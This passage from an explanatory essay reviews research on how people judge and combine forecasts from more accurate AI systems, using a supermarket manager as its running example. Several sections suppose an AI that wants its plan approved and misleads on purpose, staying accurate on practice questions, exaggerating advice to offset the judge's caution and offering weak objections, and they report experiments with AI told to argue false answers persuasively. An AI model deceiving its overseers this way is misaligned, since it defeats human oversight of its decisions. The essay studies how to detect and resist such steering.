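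Studies that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for each factor in the original meta-analysis, one at a time, including whether people or the AI were better to begin with. But they did not give a separate estimate for when the AI is better, the case that matters for a judge trying to keep up. In the three studies with data on individual trials, people learned to side with the better AI over time, but only when they had informative signals.

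The work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026. idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how far the finding applies to language models. Chatbots could make feedback easier to give, since they can tailor it to the person. The design of the help may matter too. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, in which people made decisions about patients with help from an AI. Their decisions were more accurate when the AI had learned to choose its form of support for each person than when it always gave a recommendation with an explanation.

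Learning from feedback is hard in forecasting because outcomes arrive late and each one provides little information. In the invented five-arm test, researchers needed about 50 questions to have a good chance of detecting that the AI was better than the person. A manager comparing her own record with the assistant's also needs many outcomes, but she may approve only two or three large plans a year.

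She could practise on quicker questions, such as next week's sales or whether a delivery will arrive on time, and collect 50 outcomes in a few months. She would learn how well the assistant forecasts sales and deliveries, but much less about how well it forecasts for a site that nobody has built. An AI that wanted its own plan approved could also be accurate on every practice question and still give her a false number for the strike.

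## When people follow misleading advice

Overreliance means following advice more than its accuracy warrants, and underreliance means following it less than its accuracy warrants. A forecast's final score isn't enough to identify either, because it depends on how good the person's first estimate was, how good the advice was and how far the person moved towards the advice. Bad advice can even make a forecast more accurate, as it did for many people in the trial with the bad assistant.

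### From advice to final forecast

If a person gives the advice a weight of w, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it), her final forecast is

final = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

Suppose the true value is 100, an adviser says 150, and two people each move halfway (w = 0.5).

| Own estimate | Advice | Final forecast | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 150 | 105 | 40 | 5 |
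| 130 | 150 | 140 | 30 | 40 |

Both people receive equally bad advice and respond to it in the same way. The first becomes more accurate because her estimate was too low and the advice was too high, so the errors nearly cancel. The second becomes less accurate because his estimate was wrong in the same direction as the advice. A more discerning person who started at 60 and ignored the advice of 150 would have kept an error of 40, which is much larger than the error of the person who followed it.

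If a forecaster's estimate and the advice are both too high or both too low, moving towards the advice helps only if the advice is closer to the truth. If one is too high and the other too low, moving halfway helps as long as the advice's error is less than three times the forecaster's. For example, if the true value is 100 and she starts at 60, moving halfway helps for any advice between 60 and 220.

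A gain in accuracy therefore does not show that people can tell good advice from bad. Better evidence would be a higher w for good advice than for bad advice on similar questions. When a question has only two options, w is either 0 or 1, so researchers count how often people switch to the adviser's answer.

### Weights in a forecasting game

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) measured these weights in an online game that 69 people played as a university course assignment. Players acted as city managers. In each round they read some background, forecast a quantity such as the number of applications to a grant programme, saw a recommended number, and then made a final forecast. A label attributed the recommended number to the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had chosen all the numbers in advance.

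| Label on the advice | Fitted weight | 95% interval | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

The fitted weight is the single value of w that best matches all the players' final forecasts. It depends most on rounds in which the advice was far from the player's own estimate, while the last column counts every player equally. The two methods rank the sources in opposite orders, so the game is not evidence that people trusted the company's AI most. Each source also appeared in only two rounds, with different tasks and always in the same order.

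The experiment does not show whether people gave more weight to more accurate advice, because Liu and Sinchaisri did not make that comparison. It does show errors partly cancelling. Players saw both AI recommendations in three of the last four rounds. In two of those three, the researchers set the company AI's number as far from the truth as the personal AI's but on the opposite side, so averaging the two would have given a perfect forecast. Players' average error in those two rounds was 24.9, compared with 30.3 in the round with the company AI's ordinary advice, though the difference could be chance (95% interval from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher). Much of the remaining error arose because players still gave some weight to their own first estimates.

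### Judging an answer by how it sounds

A person who cannot check an answer has to go by its presentation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability that a model's calculations gave to its answer. They scored both on discrimination between right and wrong answers, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information about reliability that was in the models' internal confidence.

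Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without making them better judges. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and said how sure it was, a difference that could easily be chance. They trusted an answer much more when it began with "I am sure" than when it began with "I am not sure".

Stated confidence can therefore help when it matches the model's internal confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at responses where it did, people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers did not become more accurate, probably because they knew too little to find better ones. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A manager who learns that the AI is unsure about a strike still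 needs some other way to estimate the risk.

An AI's stated confidence also affects how sure people are of their own judgement. In Li, Yang and colleagues' *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), 270 people predicted strangers' incomes from eight facts about each person. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80%. The people were right about 64% of the time throughout, but their confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's and was still closer to it than at the start when they predicted alone again.

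This made calibration worse for most of them. While the AI was present, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level of confidence took them further from their real accuracy. At the start, more confident people were slightly more accurate (r = 0.17), but by the last stage this relationship had almost disappeared (r = 0.03). Telling people immediately whether each prediction was right weakened the drift.

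### An AI that understates its confidence

The same drift can improve people's calibration if the AI's predictions are less confident than theirs. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment from November 2026 in which 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. This was a classification task, not forecasting. The novices first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100, each time seeing the prediction of an image-recognition model that was right 94% of the time. Finally, they took a test without seeing answers or predictions.

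Three groups of 100 people saw the same model's predictions in different forms. The first group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. The second saw corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy, and the third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Seeing the cautious probabilities reduced people's calibration error from 0.063 to 0.041, while the error hardly changed in the other two groups. This error is the calibration part of the Brier score, so the improvement was about 0.02 on that scale.

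The novices were far too confident at first. Nearly half of their estimates were 10% or lower or 90% or higher, yet they put only about 70% of the cells in the right category. The corrected model gave equally extreme probabilities for over 80% of the pictures. Those probabilities were justified, but they gave novices no example of uncertainty to follow. Novices who saw the cautious version gave less extreme estimates for easy and hard cells alike, without learning which cells were hard to judge. Their accuracy in sorting the cells rose by about as much as the other groups'.

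If an AI understates its confidence while in use, giving 70% when it has good grounds for 95%, a manager relying on it has a worse number for her decision. The paper recommends keeping the accurate probability available and labelling any softened version as a teaching aid. People were tested immediately after training, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

### Ignoring good advice

In many experiments, people's larger mistake is following the AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed about 41,000 judgements from ten datasets. The tasks had two possible answers and included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether an offender would be arrested again. The AI was right 77% of the time and disagreed with the person in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time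 when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

People followed correct advice more often than wrong advice (34% against 20%), but they mostly kept their original answers. In 100 typical cases, the AI would rightly contradict a person 21 times, and she would ignore it in about 14 of them. It would wrongly contradict her 13 times, and she would follow it in about 3. Ignoring correct advice would lose her about five times as many right answers as following wrong advice. She would be right about 69 times alone, 74 times with advice and 77 times if she always copied the AI, so advice would close a little over half the gap between her and the AI. These figures are averages over very different tasks.

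People are sometimes more willing to change their answers. In the income experiment by Li and colleagues, people whose AI acted as an adviser switched to its answer in more than 60% of disagreements. Others may never ask for advice. In ten rounds of the city game, players had to type a short code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's number, and 20 of the 69 never saw it. Even when the code had four characters, players saw the advice in only half the rounds.

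Berger and colleagues distinguish a general reluctance to take advice from an inability to tell right advice from wrong. Reluctance alone can make people less accurate. In one dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people would have done much better by agreeing with it more often. But if people take more advice without judging it any better, they move closer to copying the AI. It would be more useful for them to get better at telling right advice from wrong, and explanations from the AI produced no clear overall improvement in that ability.

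### Estimating first

Asking people to commit to an estimate before they see the AI's advice might make them think for themselves. The players in the city game and the people predicting incomes all did this, and many of them still moved a long way towards its advice. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much an early estimate helps.

Berger and colleagues tested a stricter version in which people never see the AI's answer. If a person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen either answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this rule using answers people had already given without help. In all ten datasets, the rule did better than showing people the advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

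When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who saw its advice switched to its answer. But when the AI was wrong, they rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who saw the advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. In those cases, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. The rule succeeds because the AI is usually right, so it would suit a company that mainly wants more right answers. It offers less protection if the AI is wrong about the one plan that matters.

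### Seeing the adviser's record

Knowing how often an adviser has been right should help people decide how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with students who answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI. The researchers had told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In each of the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer with some students and the wrong answer with others. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

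The table shows how often the AI talked students round in the fifth conversation, where it always disagreed with them.

| Fifth question | Four right answers before | Four wrong answers before |
|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

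Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference, and even four false arguments in a row did not make students noticeably more suspicious of the fifth. With feedback, students who had seen four errors were much harder to persuade, although the AI still persuaded 61% of those who were unsure. Trust tended to start high and fall when the AI made mistakes.

The third row is the most worrying for oversight. These students had answered the fifth question correctly, with an average confidence of about 95%, before the AI argued for the wrong answer. Two-thirds of those who had seen the AI be right four times gave in, compared with 38% of those who had heard the same kind of truthful arguments without learning that the arguments were correct. A good record made the false advice more effective, so a manager who had checked her AI's past forecasts might be the most easily misled.

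The questions tested science and reasoning rather than forecasting, and the AI was told to be as persuasive as possible. Much of its influence came from the conversation itself. In the experiment with confident students, another group saw a message that gave the AI's answer without an argument. Across all conditions, the message changed 17% of final answers and the conversations changed 42%.

### Asking for counterarguments

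None of these experiments tested whether people judge advice better when they ask the AI for the case against its own answer. The good assistant in the earlier forecasting trial was told to give arguments on both sides, but this was one of several instructions, so nobody can tell how much the counterarguments helped.

Asking the AI for objections may not be enough, because an AI aiming to get the warehouse plan approved can offer weak ones and answer them convincingly. Its reply also makes the explanation longer, and the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people find longer explanations more convincing whether or not the answer is right. A separate AI without that aim would be a better source of objections, but it would help only if it could find the real problem and the manager could recognise which AI was right.

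### Mistakes and deliberate misleading

An AI that makes honest mistakes will sometimes forecast too high and sometimes too low, and its past accuracy is some guide to its next forecast, but an AI that misleads on purpose can choose which question to lie about and in which direction. It can also allow for the judge's caution. If it expects her to estimate 60 and move halfway towards its advice, it can say 240 to make her end at 150. Liu and Sinchaisri work out this strategy for an adviser who wants to steer the final decision to a chosen target. Giving advice only half the weight doesn't protect the judge from an adviser who knows the weight, unless the exaggerated number makes her suspicious.

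An AI can exaggerate only so far, because a probability must lie between 0% and 100%. If the manager thinks a strike is 40% likely and always moves halfway to the AI's forecast, a forecast of 0% can bring her down only to 20%. A second AI also makes her harder to steer, but in this model only if the first cannot be sure that she will consult it. If she always consults the second AI and the first can predict its answer, the first can adjust its own forecast to cancel the second's influence exactly.

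If she consults the second AI only some of the time, no single number from the first AI will bring her final forecast to that AI's target both with and without the second AI's advice. She is best protected when she consults the second AI about 60% of the time, assuming she gives equal weight to her own estimate and to each AI she consults. Even then, her final forecast typically misses the first AI's target by only about a fifth of the distance between that target and the second AI's number. This result comes from a simple formula, and no experiment has tested it.

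People also find it hard to tell when an AI is misleading them on purpose. In the first of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who had feedback noticed that the AI was often wrong. But when asked why, they rated honest error and instructions to mislead as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). This matters because the manager should discount an AI's forecasts in general if it is bad at forecasting, but if it is dishonest, she should be most suspicious where a false answer would serve its goals, even if everything else it says is accurate.

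AI is also better than most people at deliberate persuasion. In the quiz experiment that mixed trivia with short-term forecasts, Liu and colleagues paid human persuaders for success. Claude outperformed them by 3 percentage points when arguing for right answers and by 10 points when arguing for wrong ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four larger experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. On British policy questions, AI moved people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, while elite competitive debaters moved them by about 8. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance, and they could win up to £1,000.

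The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it makes, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to about the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05). A manager who limits how much the AI can say might therefore be harder to mislead, but she would also hear fewer of its good reasons.

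These experiments do not show how far an AI could distort a forecast, because opinions on policy have no correct answer. A convincing AI also does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but gave no more or less to charity after talking to them. The AI in the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues did raise donations, by about 21p out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers. That AI was explicitly told to persuade people to give, which may explain why the two studies had different results.

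The AI's effect on opinions had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a manager who approves a plan at the end of the conversation would make the decision before the effect faded.

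## What a person can add to a better forecaster

A judge who always copies a more accurate AI will usually do better than one who uses only her own forecasts, but mixing the two may work better still. A weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one's forecasts if the two tend to miss in different directions, because some of their errors cancel when the forecasts are combined. How much a person can add therefore depends on her accuracy and on the *error correlation*, the degree to which her forecasts and the AI's miss in the same direction on the same questions.

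### The best weight for the weaker forecaster

Suppose that neither forecaster is too high or too low on average. Let s_H be the typical size of the person's errors, s_A the typical size of the AI's, and r the correlation between them, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If a fixed rule gives the person's forecast a weight of v and the AI's a weight of 1 − v, the mean squared error of the mixture is

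v² × s_H² + (1 − v)² × s_A² + 2v(1 − v) × r × s_A × s_H

With no weight on the person, this is the AI's own error, s_A². Adding a little of her forecast reduces it only if r is less than s_A / s_H. The error is lowest when

v = (s_A² − r × s_A × s_H) / (s_H² + s_A² − 2r × s_A × s_H)

The idea goes back to a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger. The table applies the formula to a person with a typical error of 0.4, paired in turn with three increasingly accurate AIs, with a correlation of 0.5 between the person's errors and each AI's. The last three columns give mean squared errors, which are Brier scores for yes-or-no questions.

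| AI's typical error | Best weight on the person | AI alone | Best mixture | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.070 |

As the AI gets stronger, the person has less to add unless their errors also become less alike. When the person and the AI are equally good, averaging their forecasts removes a quarter of the error. When the AI is somewhat better, the person can still reduce its error by up to 8%, but her forecast helps only if it gets less than 0.46 of the weight, so a plain average is slightly worse than the AI alone. When the AI's typical error is half of hers, she has nothing to add. For her to reduce this AI's error by 8%, the correlation between their errors would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.22.

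The same result has a simpler form. If D is the average squared difference between the two sets of forecasts, then

v = ½ × (1 − prediction gap / D)

where the gap is the difference between the two Brier scores. A person can improve on the AI only if the gap is smaller than D. In the invented five-arm test, the gap was 0.08 and D was 0.04, so giving the person any weight would make the AI's forecasts worse. The rough estimate from the IARPA tournament put untrained people about 0.10 behind the best AI systems. At that distance, a person's forecasts would have to differ from the AI's by more than about 32 percentage points, in the typical case, before they could help.

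These are averages over many questions, and a person usually knows more about some questions than others. The supermarket manager may have nothing to add to most of the AI's forecasts but know that the drivers at one warehouse are furious about the plan. Her view deserves more weight in the forecast for that warehouse than in the others. If she trusts the AI to use the information well, she could also tell it what she knows and let it revise its forecast.

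The weight that gives the most accurate combined forecast also protects poorly against a false one from the AI. Suppose the manager puts the chance of a strike at 40%, but the AI reports 3% to get its plan approved. If a rule gives her forecast a weight of 0.23, which worked best when the AI was honest, the combined forecast is about 12% and the plan looks safe.

### Not knowing how good the AI is

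To use the formula, the manager needs to know the AI's accuracy and the error correlation, but she may know neither for a new kind of plan. Byun and Wilder analyse a person in this position who knows her own accuracy. She can compare the AI's forecasts with hers because asking a model for a thousand forecasts is cheap, but finding out how many were right is slow and expensive. She wants a rule that will improve on her own forecasts for every level of AI accuracy she considers possible.

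If she knew how the AI's forecasts related to the truth, any new information in them would help her. Without that knowledge, a guaranteed gain requires more. It is enough that the AI's forecasts have at least some positive relation to the truth and that its errors are unrelated or opposite to hers. She can then safely move a small distance towards the AI. If the errors may be positively correlated, she needs

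c < d × (1 − share of the variation in outcomes that her own forecasts explain)

Here c is the largest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the AI's, and d is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. (Covariance is correlation multiplied by the spreads of the two quantities.) The more of the variation her forecasts already explain, the smaller c must be relative to d. If they explain 80%, c must be less than a fifth of d.

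The judge is guaranteed only to beat her own unaided forecasts. A judge far behind the AI can meet the condition fairly easily, because she gains so much by relying on it, and Byun and Wilder regard this as a step towards automation. Their result is about when a person can safely use an AI of uncertain quality, and it does not imply that she improves the AI's forecasts.

### How alike the errors are

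Byun and Wilder also found a correlation of 0.963 between the errors of human experts and GPT-5 on 181 ForecastBench questions. On 43 social-science survey experiments, where people and GPT-5-mini forecast the size of an effect, the correlation was 0.216.

A high error correlation on yes-or-no questions, such as the first figure, does not show that a person has nothing to add, because some correlation is unavoidable when two forecasters predict the same event. If both say 30% and the event happens, both miss by 70 points in the same direction, however independently they worked. Suppose this unavoidable error contributes 0.15 to each Brier score, and each forecaster's own misjudgements, unrelated to the other's, contribute another 0.04. The error correlation is then 0.15 / 0.19, or 0.79, but averaging the two forecasts halves the 0.04 and lowers the score from 0.19 to 0.17. The unavoidable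 error is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels out of the gap between their predictions and does not affect D.

A more basic problem with the ForecastBench result is that the human forecasts look implausibly bad. Byun and Wilder report a mean squared error of 0.514 for them, about twice the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report scores on one version of the benchmark of 0.111 for the superforecasters' median and 0.145 for the general public's. Individual experts would do worse than a median, but not that much worse. Byun and Wilder's appendix describes where the forecasts came from but doesn't explain the score.

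With one of the paper's prompts, GPT-5 had to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. This should have ruined its accuracy, but its error fell from 0.451 to 0.216. Swapped yes and no outcomes in the data would produce this result. A swap would also exaggerate the correlation, because the questions both forecasters got right would appear as their largest shared errors. The paper doesn't confirm this explanation, but the ForecastBench figures are too strange to rely on.

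The figures for the survey experiments have no such anomaly. People predicted those results better than the model did, with an error of 0.0104 against 0.0285, so here the model might improve on the human forecasts. After Byun and Wilder rescaled the human forecasts to correct for systematic over- or understatement, the error was 0.00524. Adding the model's forecasts reduced it by about 3%, to 0.00510.

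They then tried to make the model's errors less like people's. In some prompts, they asked it to predict people's mistakes and correct for them. In others, they asked it to reason differently from its own first answer or from a person's explanation, or withheld the background to the question. Of 12 combinations of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments turned a positive correlation negative, lowering it from 0.216 to −0.338. The model's own forecasts became less accurate, but the mixture improved to 0.00490, about 6% better than the rescaled human forecasts alone. This is consistent with the formula, in which a less accurate source can improve the mixture more if its errors are different enough.

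Weights learned on one subject may also fail on another. When Byun and Wilder fitted weights on other topics and applied them to experiments about immigration attitudes, the error was about six times as large as with weights fitted to that topic. For several other topics, using weights fitted elsewhere made almost no difference. A manager who has learned from sales forecasts how much weight to give her own judgment therefore cannot assume that the same weight suits a forecast about strikes.

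### Mixing people, markets and models

Researchers were combining human and machine forecasts before modern language models existed. SAGE, a system built for the HFC forecasting contest, showed people forecasts from statistical models and then merged the human and machine forecasts by formula. Its developers reported that SAGE was more accurate than people working without the machine forecasts. However, the statistical models were not stronger forecasters than the people, so SAGE was mostly a test of whether a machine could help a human crowd.

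The best recent evidence that a weaker source can help also comes from experiments in which the AI was the weaker forecaster. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) took 4,974 questions that already had a forecast, mostly from a prediction market or a human crowd, and asked four openly available language models to forecast them without searching for news. The best model had a Brier score of 0.095, against 0.076 for the existing forecasts after a correction for miscalibration. A rule that combined model forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned from earlier questions, scored 0.073, which was 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). On a separate, later set of 1,173 questions, the improvement was similar in size but could have been due to chance.

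The models added less where more people had already contributed. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a large crowd leaves less information for a model to add. Similarly, a person may have less to add to the forecast of an AI that has already read everything she has.

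The models also contributed about half as much when they saw the existing forecast before making their own. If people behave similarly, a judge who wants her forecast to improve on the AI's should write hers down before she sees it. This would help even if a formula combined the two forecasts, so the benefit doesn't depend on whether estimating first also makes her more critical of advice.

Alur and colleagues, who work at the investment firm Bridgewater, mixed the forecasts of their AI system with market prices. They used 322 market questions about politics, economics and technology, each forecast on five dates:

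| Questions | AI system | Market price | Mixture | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 market questions | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| 76 ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |

In the first row, the AI was the weaker forecaster, but combining its forecasts with the market's still improved on the market alone. These scores and weights imply an error correlation of about 0.82, and the combination formula then gives a mixture score of 0.106, which matches the reported score. Even with a correlation above 0.8, the combination produced a gain of about 4%.

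The second row is closer to the judge's position because the market was the weaker source there. Mixing the market price into the AI's forecasts made them slightly worse, but the AI had apparently seen the price already, so the mixing counted it twice. In a separate comparison on the same questions, having the price improved the AI's score from 0.085 to 0.075, so the human information in the price did help a stronger forecaster. With only 76 questions, the best weight on the AI could have been anywhere from 0.42 to 1.

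An AI does not always make such good use of a human forecast. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament, then showed them the human crowd's median and let them revise. The revisions made the two models 17% to 28% more accurate. But averaging each model's first forecast with the human median worked better, scoring about 0.12 against 0.13 to 0.15 for the revised forecasts (lower is better; the paper gives slightly different figures in different places). The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and their test treated three attempts at each question as separate evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Still, it suggests that models, like people, can be worse than a simple formula at deciding how far to revise a forecast.

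In these studies, the human contribution was the combined forecast of a crowd or a market. One person's forecast is usually less accurate, so it would tend to deserve less weight.

### Trading alongside the machine

A prediction market can also combine human and machine forecasts by letting people and software trade with each other. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* reports experiments from April 2023 in which 97 researchers bet on whether published findings in their own fields would hold up when someone repeated the study. They traded for 12 hours against software agents that were not language models. Each agent represented one of 402 earlier replication studies and bought shares when a new paper resembled that study. The final price of a "will replicate" share served as the forecast.

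There were 30 findings, five from each of six fields, and the results varied by field. Compared with a market of software agents alone, the hybrid market had a smaller average error in four fields and a larger one in marketing and education. Only economics, sociology and psychology also had a market with people alone. From the published prices for those 15 findings, it is possible to work out Brier scores:

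| Forecast | Brier score, 15 findings |
|---|---|
| Software agents alone | 0.262 |
| People and agents trading together | 0.258 |
| People alone | 0.244 |
| Average of the people's price and the agents' price | 0.239 |

The plain average scored better than live trading between people and machines, but with only 15 findings, none of these differences is strong evidence. All four scores are also close to 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

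In a public review, *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the software agents predicted that all 30 findings would replicate, with prices in a narrow band. Seventeen did replicate. Beating a forecaster that gives nearly the same answer every time is weak evidence that a hybrid forecasts well. The agents were also no better than the people, so the experiment cannot show what people add to a better forecaster.

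### When the people were clearly behind

Two studies did combine people with language models that were more accurate than they were, and they reached opposite results.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used a test taken by neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models. Each saw two versions of a study's summary, one with the real results and one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The models were right slightly more often. A formula then combined the answers, giving more weight to confident ones. Adding a person improved every combination of models. Pairing a model with a person also worked better than pairing it with another model, because people and models found different questions hard.

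Teams with a person were reliably better than teams without one only when the formula took into account how sure everyone was. If a person can tell when she is likely to be right, the formula can give her more weight on those questions instead of the same weight on all of them. But Yáñez and colleagues deliberately avoided the strongest models and used test cases on which the models' lead over people was smaller, and they warn that a much stronger teammate could remove the benefit. All three models also came from one family, so it is not surprising that adding a person helped more than adding another model.

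Csaszar and colleagues found no such benefit in their tournament on crowdfunding projects, where the gap was much larger. Besides merging the best investor with Gemini, they tried other pairings of a person and a model, and none did better than Gemini alone. The only pair that did slightly better was Gemini and another model, GPT-5 Mini.

If the aim is to find a second forecaster with different errors, another AI may be cheaper and more accurate than a person. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, so adding more of the same kind helps little. The best groups combined accurate models that differed from one another, and xAI's Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts were less like the others'. To add something to such a group, a person has to differ from all of its models,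 not just one.

### The case for superforecasters plus AI

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in a lasting role for superforecasters, argues that superforecasters and AI will make the best forecasts together because they have different strengths. It cites forecasters who think that AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather, sport and finance, but struggles with geopolitics, where data are sparse and context matters more. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, told the *New York Times* that people still have a role because machines rely on the past when conditions are changing.

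If that is right, the errors of superforecasters and AI should be less alike than the errors of two AI systems, which makes mixing them more useful under the combination formula. The gain is largest when the two forecasters are equally accurate, as the best people and the best AI systems roughly were by summer 2026. The mixture's error is then (1 + r) / 2 times the error of either one, where r is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.8 would give a 10% improvement, and 0.95 would give 2.5%. The results from Alur and colleagues and from Tiwari and colleagues show that gains of a few per cent are realistic when the two sources are close in accuracy.

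Good Judgment cites no trial in which superforecasters working with AI beat the AI alone, and its examples of AI's weaknesses date from early 2026, before the AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. Superforecasters who now consult the same models may also make the same errors as those models. Even if the company is right about its own forecasters, the argument doesn't extend to the supermarket manager, who is much further behind the AI and so would need more unusual knowledge to improve on it.

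Good Judgment also mentions coming up with the right questions, which benchmarks leave out. An ordinary judge may have most to offer here. The manager could improve the AI's forecasts without making any of her own by asking it what happens if the motorway to the new site floods, or whether it has counted the drivers' overtime. Forecasting experiments give participants the questions, so none has measured how much such questions would help.

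## Whether help still works when the predictor gets stronger

Even if the supermarket manager can add little to a much better forecaster's predictions, an assistant could still bring her own forecasts close enough to the forecaster's for her to judge its plans. But AI forecasters keep improving while her own skill stays the same, and an assistant that closes most of a small gap in accuracy might close much less of a large one.

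The table continues the invented five-arm test, in which the person alone has a Brier score of 0.20. Each of the last three columns shows the assisted judge's score under a different assumption about how help changes as the AI improves. The share of the gap closed is in brackets.

| AI alone | Prediction gap | Help always worth 0.05 | Help always closes 62.5% | Judge stays 0.03 behind the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
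| 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.15 (62.5%) | 0.15 (62.5%) | 0.15 (62.5%) |
| 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 (42%) | 0.125 (62.5%) | 0.11 (75%) |
| 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.15 (31%) | 0.10 (62.5%) | 0.07 (81%) |

The judge's accuracy rises as fast as the AI's only in the last column, where she has to close a growing share of the gap. If she closes a constant share, the distance between her and the AI doubles from 0.03 to 0.06.

### How help could keep up

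An AI assistant can pass on facts and arguments that the judge can check for herself. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant designed to offer evidence rather than opinions. Groups of four or five baseball fans made forecasts about Major League games, 34 in total, and had four and a half minutes to discuss each forecast by text chat. For each question, the assistant joined a randomly chosen half of the groups. It followed the conversation, searched the web when it detected a gap in what the group knew, and posted short facts with their sources. It wrote 18% of the messages in those groups.

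When predicting which team would win and by how much, groups with the agent made errors 25% smaller than groups without it (p = 0.006). They picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for groups without the agent (p = 0.050). In one game, a group doubted the San Francisco Giants because of their pitching, and the agent reported that the Giants' pitcher had done well in recent games. The group shifted its prediction towards San Francisco but still predicted a narrow win for Boston, which won by two runs.

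The agent made no clear difference on the other type of question, whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line (p = 0.481). Schumann and colleagues suggest that people knew too little about run totals to forecast them much better than chance. Another possible reason is that bookmakers set the line using the public facts the agent could find, so repeating those facts would not help anyone beat it.

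The evidence is limited. Each type of question covered only about half the games, and the difference between the two types was not quite significant (p = 0.059). Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, which sells the chat platform. An agent with unrestricted web access may also have found betting odds or a pundit's pick, and could then have given a group a forecast in the form of a fact. The experiment compared groups with and without the agent, so it doesn't measure what share of the gap was closed.

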